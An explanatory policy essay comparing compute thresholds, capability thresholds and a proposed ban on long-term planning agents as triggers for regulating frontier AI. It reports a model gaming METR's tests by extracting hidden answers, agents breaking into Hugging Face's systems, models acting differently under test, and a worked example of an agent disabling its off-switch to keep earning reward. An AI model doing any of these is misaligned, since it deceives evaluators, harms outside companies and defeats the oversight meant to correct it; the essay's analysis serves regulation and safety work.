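In the United States, the 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about planned training runs as well as those under way. It also covered data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but states have since adopted its figure for models.

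All three state laws have two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", with fairly light duties. In Illinois, for example, a frontier developer's report on a new model covers facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit as well, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Akerman, another law firm, estimates that the Illinois thresholds cover perhaps a dozen companies.

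New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million (DLA Piper, 2025). In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue.

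The state laws also define the harms they are meant to prevent. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. California and New York use nearly identical definitions. Training compute is a useful proxy for these dangers only if models above the compute threshold are more likely to cause them.

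### The case for compute

The argument starts with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as its developer uses more data, parameters and compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler argue that capability brings risk because someone can use a more capable model for more harmful purposes, and because more people will rely on it, so its failures have greater consequences.

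The relationship between compute and any particular ability is much less regular. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way benchmarks score answers. If the jumps are real, they are a good reason to examine the largest models, where developers are most likely to encounter a new ability. They are also a reason not to infer a particular danger from the amount of compute.

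The strongest practical argument for using training compute is that a developer knows in advance how much a run will use, so it can protect the model's parameters against theft from the start of training, and officials can arrange evaluations before release. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests and user numbers as a first filter because these come too late, although they accept that both can be more closely related to the risk than compute is.

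A high compute threshold also exempts nearly all developers. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A small agency could realistically examine all of them.

### How developers gain capability without crossing the line

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other work done after pre-training. Until around September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth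 of the pre-training compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total by a factor of about nine. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP, its replacement would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the states' threshold and just above the EU's. The size of the saving is uncertain, because Epoch AI had limited data and the effect varies between benchmarks.

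Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon have to increase their whole training budget to keep making progress. The drop may therefore have been temporary, but it was part of a longer slowdown. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. A common estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three times that is below 10²⁶. Some of the best models of that period may therefore fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model.

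The definitions in these laws are broad enough to include reinforcement learning, which is better than counting pre-training alone now that post-training can use so much compute. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

Developers can also improve performance after training by using more compute each time the model works on a problem. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 50,000 reasoning tokens each, it needs 5,000 times as much. On some problems the extra compute produces much better answers, but the training compute stays the same.

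*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reports that every regime it surveys triggers on training compute and none on inference, the use of a trained model. The survey covers only three regimes: the AI Act, the revoked American order and a British code without statutory force. The Illinois act fits the same pattern, however, because its definition counts only the original training run and later changes to the model. The paper also suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does enough work at inference. It gives no measurement for that figure, which is better read as an illustration than as a rule for converting between training and inference compute.

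It isn't clear how a legislature could write a threshold for inference compute. The total compute used to run a model mostly reflects its popularity. Pistillo and colleagues note that for a widely used system, this total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, even if every answer is short. Compute per task is more closely related to ability, but users often set it after release. A legislature could instead require developers to test models with a large amount of inference compute, but that wouldn't identify which models to test.

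Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then uses the parent to generate a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes another 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller model with 70 billion parameters is trained on that text and 14 trillion other tokens. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total is 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which includes generating the text but not training the parent. The smaller model falls below the EU line even though it may have acquired many of the parent's abilities. Counting the parent's training would close the gap but put many weak models over the line, since a tiny model can also learn from a giant one.

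A compute threshold could also miss important changes that companies make to open models. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts the many businesses that make minor adjustments. But if a little reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability, a company could make a model much more capable while staying well below that threshold.

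Even without these techniques, the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute would. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. The estimate predates much of the recent progress in reasoning models, so it may understate the current rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less.

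Developers keep increasing the compute used in their largest training runs, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Crowell & Moring reports projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of them will be far behind the frontier by then. A regulator could end up reviewing many ordinary models while missing a smaller, more dangerous one.

### Four ways to repair the threshold

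The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker rejects compute thresholds more fundamentally. In Ansari's summary of her view, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism lacks nuance about the purpose of a threshold, which they would use only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The regulator could require some safeguards as a precaution, provided it could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

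This answers the complaint that many large models are harmless, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model. The state definitions depend entirely on compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the laws no matter what it can do. Illinois encourages developers to report critical incidents involving such models but doesn't require them to.

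A better defence of the compute threshold is that the largest models often show what smaller ones will soon be able to do. If a frontier model is good at finding software flaws, reviewing it gives governments and software companies time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. Pistillo and colleagues make this argument, which holds even if the threshold misses some dangerous models. But it depends on new abilities appearing first in models above the threshold, which becomes less likely as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and inference. Governments and companies will also have little time to prepare if open models catch up within a year.

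Legislators could keep changing the threshold, but it is hard to say in which direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a smaller training run can now produce the same abilities. But Heim and Koessler note that a regulator may need to raise it, either because experience shows that models just above it are safe or because cheaper computing brings in small developers who can't afford to comply. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself, while the Illinois threshold is part of the statute, so changing it would take another act of the legislature.

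One proposal is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. If a new algorithm achieves the same performance with half the operations, each operation would count twice. This measure would track capability more closely, but the regulator would first have to establish how efficient the algorithm was, and developers have commercial reasons to keep that secret. It would therefore lack much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

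With the additional criteria in *Annex XIII*, the Commission could designate the distilled model at 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because of its benchmark results or because 10,000 businesses use it. Other criteria could also allow for differences between types of model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models for different kinds of data currently use vastly different amounts of compute, so a single figure can't mean the same thing for all of them. But these criteria delay review, because benchmark results and user numbers arrive late and the Commission has to notice the model before it can designate it.

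The last option is to select companies instead of models. The state laws do this in part, using revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties. Revenue is easy to check and a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an audit, but it is a weak indicator of danger. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would have no revenue, even if its models were dangerous. The laws also require a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. This excludes high-revenue companies such as supermarket chains, but it also means the revenue test can't cover any company that falls below the compute threshold.

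Spending on research and development would be a better trigger for review than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Over the same period, its new flagship model probably took less compute to train than its predecessor. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in both years, whether it spent the money on pre-training, reinforcement learning or a parent model for distillation. A fixed sum also buys more computation as chips improve, so the threshold would partly adjust itself, though not necessarily at the right rate.

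A spending threshold would still miss a company that achieved frontier results cheaply, much as a headcount threshold could miss DeepSeek. Companies would also disagree about what counts as AI research, and a firm might buy a finished model from someone else. Accountants are familiar with these problems, which seem easier to manage than measuring effective compute. It may be most promising to select companies by research spending and keep using compute to identify less well-known developers. The regulator would then have to decide which of a selected company's models to examine, including those used only internally.

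### How compute does on the six tests

Training compute clearly passes the timing test, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also passes the test about harmless systems for now, because few models reach it and those that do only face review. The threshold will probably do worse on this second test as more models reach it.

Training compute has mixed results on the two tests about observation and disguise. An outsider can in principle work out the size of a training run from the chips used and how long they ran, but not from the finished model alone. A developer would struggle to hide thousands of chips running for weeks. Staying under the compute threshold is easier, because distillation and reinforcement learning have reduced how much capability a developer gives up by training with less compute.

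Training compute fails the test of lasting validity. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance may have fallen about tenfold when reasoning models arrived, and no legislature updates a statute that quickly. Compute also does poorly on the test about harm. More compute usually means more capability, and therefore more potential for harm, among language models built in the same way at the same time. But the relationship is too loose to show which model is more dangerous when they differ in method, year or type of data.

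These failures are acceptable in a trigger if the regulator has another way to select models below the compute threshold for review. The EU has one, but the state laws do not.

A regulator also can't tell from training compute which design decisions to review. The size of a training run is itself a design decision, but two developers can choose the same size and differ on most other decisions. Suppose each trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One uses nearly all of it on pre-training and releases a chatbot that answers questions. The other uses half on reinforcement learning, rewards the model for completing long tasks, and gives it access to a company's servers. A regulator should ask very different questions about the second model's rewards and access, but both models cross the same compute threshold, so both developers have the same basic duties. Those duties mostly concern the finished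 model's risks and how the developer manages them, although the EU also requires some documentation of design choices.

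## Capability thresholds as the trigger for review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework built around capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which the developer takes on extra duties. A regulator could use similar thresholds to choose which models to review. It would examine any model that could, for example, break into well-defended computer systems, whether the developer trained it with 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would not avoid review by distilling a model to stay under a compute threshold.

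These frameworks are company policies, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a document explaining how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice. Companies still largely choose the thresholds themselves.

### From a harm to a set of duties

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, the steps from the harm to the duties are these:

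1. Name a harm. OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A wave of automated cyberattacks might cause that.
2. Describe an ability that would make the harm more likely. A model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.
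3. Build a test. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and may follow them with slower work such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous results.
4. Set a level. For each automated test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold.
5. Attach duties. A High model needs protection against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

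OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It doesn't set thresholds for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, partly because it considers that danger less well understood. A regulator that copied the list would also favor dangers that developers already know how to test for.

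Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI could therefore confirm this sign only after months of acceleration.

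Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It also assesses whether a model could automate AI research. Until early 2026, its main threshold for this was whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

### Who decides that a model has reached a level

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends a decision. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't determine the decision. Anthropic likewise decides for itself whether its models have crossed its thresholds.

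This discretion matters even when everyone agrees on the level. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The framework offers support for both sides, because its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but its list of duties requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without mentioning that condition.

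A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold originally described a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the new version requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report it published with that model in May 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because help of any other kind no longer counts. The wording does set a higher bar. It may also be easier to test, but a regulator couldn't let the company it regulates decide alone whether that justifies the higher bar.

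*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three options for who assigns models to levels. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Legislators have more authority but are slow, and their categories are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies each decision against published criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also distrust self-assessment by companies, given its record in other industries. They want outside auditors with secure access to confidential information to examine the whole company as well as its models. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, such an auditor could have asked OpenAI how it interpreted its duties for the model.

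### How OpenAI and Anthropic judged their 2026 models

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes how the company reached a firmer conclusion.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It produced a web page that could take control of a visitor's computer, and it found a way to give an ordinary user account full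 control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

The evidence is impressive, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. The expert work OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Later results support the decision. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

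It is less clear whether OpenAI did what its framework required at that level. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest training run on August 28, after adding new security requirements. The 2025 framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI evidently thought its new requirements were enough, but the framework contains no standard that an outsider could check them against. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports.

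For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, Anthropic judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Yet it also said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the CB-2 wording that Anthropic had replaced shortly before. The practical effect may have been small, because gentic.news reports that Anthropic applied protective measures for both levels anyway. If so, Anthropic's caution is reassuring about that release but not about the threshold, which required less.

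Anthropic had more trouble with its AI research threshold. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, one test measured how much the model could speed up code, and the threshold was a 100-fold speedup. With an experimental set-up, the model achieved 427-fold. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, but it relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process for making release decisions was breaking down. The staff may well have been right, since people who use a model every day know its faults. But they had an interest in the answer, and an official would find it difficult to check their opinions.

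### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A law with a numerical threshold might seem to remove this kind of judgement. The best-known number for general ability is the 50% time horizon, which the non-profit research group METR developed. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks and records how often it succeeds. It also estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to about a day. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

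p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

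When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to treat these attempts. The last column below shows what would happen under a hypothetical law requiring review at 40 hours.

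| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No review |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Review |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Review |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a law that adopted its standard method would have exempted Sol. If the law had instead told METR to discard attempts that involved cheating, Sol would have needed a review. How the law treats uncertainty matters just as much. If officials must show that the whole confidence interval lies above 40 hours, Sol is exempt under both ways of scoring cheating for which METR gave an interval. If the developer must show that the whole interval lies below 40 hours, Sol needs a review under both, though only narrowly when cheating counts as failure.

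How a law should treat cheating on a test depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. If legislators want to know whether a model can do useful research, cheating should count as failure, because a stolen answer produces no research. If they are worried about a model breaking into systems or escaping control, an attempt that gets round the test's defences is evidence of that ability. If a law aimed at those risks counted cheating as failure, a model could avoid review by cheating more.

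Crossing a threshold only triggers a review, so it would be safest to review a model if any reasonable scoring method puts it above the threshold. For models that underperform on tests, OpenAI's framework similarly uses a cautious upper estimate of their ability.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. METR used the evidence sensibly, but the most important part of that evidence came from the company whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

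### The ability is known only after the money is spent

The main objection to a capability threshold is that capabilities result from design decisions, so the review comes after those decisions have been made. By the time the developer learns what the model can do, it has already paid to train the model and has a strong reason to dispute an unfavourable result. Someone could also steal the model by then, or it could do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An official who wanted a different reward scheme would have to ask the company to discard a finished product.

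Supporters of capability thresholds reply that developers can predict abilities from smaller models and test a large one while it is still in training. Predictions usually start from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In a simple scaling law,

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, L₀ is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and a and b are numbers that the developer estimates from small runs. Suppose that L₀ is 0.5, a run of 10²² FLOP gives a loss of 1.0, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the difference. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP should then reach 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.70.

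Such predictions of loss can be very accurate. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But not every ability followed the trend. On one reasoning test, models had done worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 abruptly reversed the pattern. These results come from one company and predate reasoning models. Developers have published few dated forecasts of dangerous abilities, so there is little evidence of how accurate those would be.

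In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, makes the more ambitious proposal that developers compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, and agree on limits that nobody will cross until monitoring has improved. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, this average would be 0.69. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the average is about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A regulator could use that range as a warning to examine a model more closely, but couldn't tell from it whether to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

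Perplexity also misses the progress that caused problems for compute thresholds. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

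Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75, for a total loss of 975. Another splits the same passage into 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, for a total of 1,020. The second company's loss per token is lower, but its model predicts the passage less well. A regulator could correct for this by giving every company the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that perplexity would have to be one measure among several.

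A forecast can also start from an existing model. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of control. The later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR considered it a low-risk improvement. The forecast held, but it covered only a modest improvement. METR also checked whether the architecture, the training incentives or what the model could access had changed in ways that might increase the risk. An evaluator can extrapolate from one model to the next only if it knows which design decisions the developer has changed.

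OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development because of early test results, which came a few weeks before its final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Tests during development can still miss abilities that appear later in training or when someone finds a better way to use the model, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound.

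A regulator could allow for late gains by setting a lower warning level. If time horizons doubled every four months and officials wanted six months' notice before models reached 40 hours, the warning level would be 40 / 2^1.5, or about 14 hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could reliably measure a model near the warning level but not one near 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the warning level, at 11.3 hours, even with cheating counted as failure, and its confidence interval extended well past 14 hours. However, the doubling time is a forecast, and a sudden jump in time horizons would shorten the notice.

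### Capability thresholds and the six tests

Capability thresholds meet the harm test better than compute thresholds do, because each is based on a particular danger. They are most useful for misuse, where a person supplies the bad intention and needs only a capable tool. They are less useful for predicting what a model will do on its own. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a new level of ability.

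Capability thresholds tend to trigger review too late, although warning levels and tests during training help. Outsiders can measure a model's abilities, but only with the developer's cooperation. To evaluate Sol, METR needed access to the model's reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI supplied both. A regulator would need a legal right to the same access.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests lowers its score on capability tests without removing the ability, which is why OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because some models behave differently in tests. But a developer can stay under a threshold honestly by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Claude Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and biology than Anthropic's strongest models partly for that reason, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude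 Opus 5*. In such a case, the threshold has led the developer to make a safer design decision, and a regulator could ask to see the evidence for it.

A capability threshold catches few harmless systems if the tests are good. Many of the models it catches will also be useful, because people who defend software need to find the same flaws as people who attack it. A description such as "can find unknown flaws without help" should remain meaningful for years, but the tests quickly become too easy. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

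A regulator also can't test every model, so it would still need a first filter, such as training compute or research spending. Toh and Jain would use training compute to set a minimum level of scrutiny, which test results could raise but not lower.

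## A ban on one training objective: long-term planning agents

A developer decides what to reward before training begins, so a rule about that decision can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) proposes such a rule. It argues that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. This would restrict the design itself rather than trigger a review. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, are among the paper's five authors.

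### What the rule would prohibit

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to favour whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy in September 2024 that reinforcement learning agents trained for long-term goals are the central example. The definition doesn't specify how long "long" is, and it applies whether or not the goal is good. Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless and even magnificent. He wants to ban them because nobody knows how to make one that could escape human control but would choose not to. He would relax the ban if researchers worked out how.

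The ban covers only "sufficiently capable" agents. Regulators would identify them in three steps:

1. List the abilities an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure.
2. Estimate the resources and the kind of training that could produce those abilities.
3. Treat every long-term planning agent trained with that much as dangerously capable, whether or not it has shown the abilities.

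Regulators would therefore judge an agent's capability by the resources used to build it, not by test results. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) points out that the *Science* article gives no figure for these resources. Training compute is the only specific criterion the article suggests. In the interview, Cohen said the safe level might be in the 10²⁰s of FLOP or perhaps in the 10³⁰s. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover most frontier models, while one of 10³⁰ would probably cover none.

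The article also proposes mandatory reporting and production controls to stop people from building these agents illegally. For other countries, Cohen suggests either treaties with verification or limits on their access to the necessary hardware.

### From reward to a motive for taking control

Cohen and two colleagues published the underlying argument in 2022. An article in The Conversation explains it with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. An RL agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. A capable agent would test this, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would find that the reward depends on what the camera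 sees.

From then on, the best plan is to make the camera see a 1 forever. People or an asteroid might interfere with the camera. The agent can always reduce these risks a little further by using more energy to protect the camera, so it competes with people for energy without limit.

The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that tampering would benefit it, and that the agent would lose little by experimenting with its own inputs. The last assumption is that the agent could take control through some course of action.

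The time horizon matters because taking control costs something now and pays off later. RL researchers usually express this with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each later reward:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. A γ of 0.99 gives about 100 steps, and 0.9999 gives about 10,000.

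Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and people have a 0.1% chance of switching it off after each step. It could spend 50 steps without reward disabling the switch, and after that people could never switch it off.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total if it keeps working | 91 | 909 |
| Total if it disables the switch first | 61 | 9,950 |

Both agents have the same task and reward. The short-horizon agent does better by leaving the switch alone, but the long-horizon agent can increase its total reward more than tenfold by disabling it.

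This calculation assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximise reward, but a trained network might not. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, so the network could learn habits, such as doing what users ask, without aiming for reward itself. Cohen notes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and he says that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects advanced RL agents to be different, because those that consider many hypotheses about the source of reward, and act on what they learn, should perform better. That is plausible but unproven. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a current model will sometimes pursue the score instead of the task, but it doesn't show that a model would seize control to protect its score.

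### Why tests would not settle the matter

CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, describes the difficulty of testing each agent and banning only those that misbehave. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to escape, and it might succeed. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is released.

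Cohen expects tests of this kind to work for years on weaker agents, then fail on the first agent that recognizes them as tests. If so, hundreds of papers reporting successful tests would be no reassurance. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the other half of the dilemma, because people learned what OpenAI's agents were willing to do only when the agents did it to a real company.

The argument is persuasive about agents that can recognise every test, but it leaves a regulator with no evidence that could clear a particular system. A developer that had built a safe long-term planner would have to wait for a theory that proved it safe, and until then the system's good behaviour would be treated as almost no evidence of safety.

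### What an inspector could read from a training set-up

An official can learn from an older RL system's discount factor how much weight its training gave to later rewards. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Its discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, which gives an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes of game time at 2.1 seconds per 16 steps. Rewards beyond that horizon still counted. A reward 40 minutes away, at the end of an average game, had about 5.5% of the weight of an immediate one.

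A regulator can learn very little about a language model from the same number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that nearly all implementations of the method set γ to 1, because the reward scores the whole response. The formula then gives an infinite horizon, even for a chatbot rewarded for one polite paragraph.

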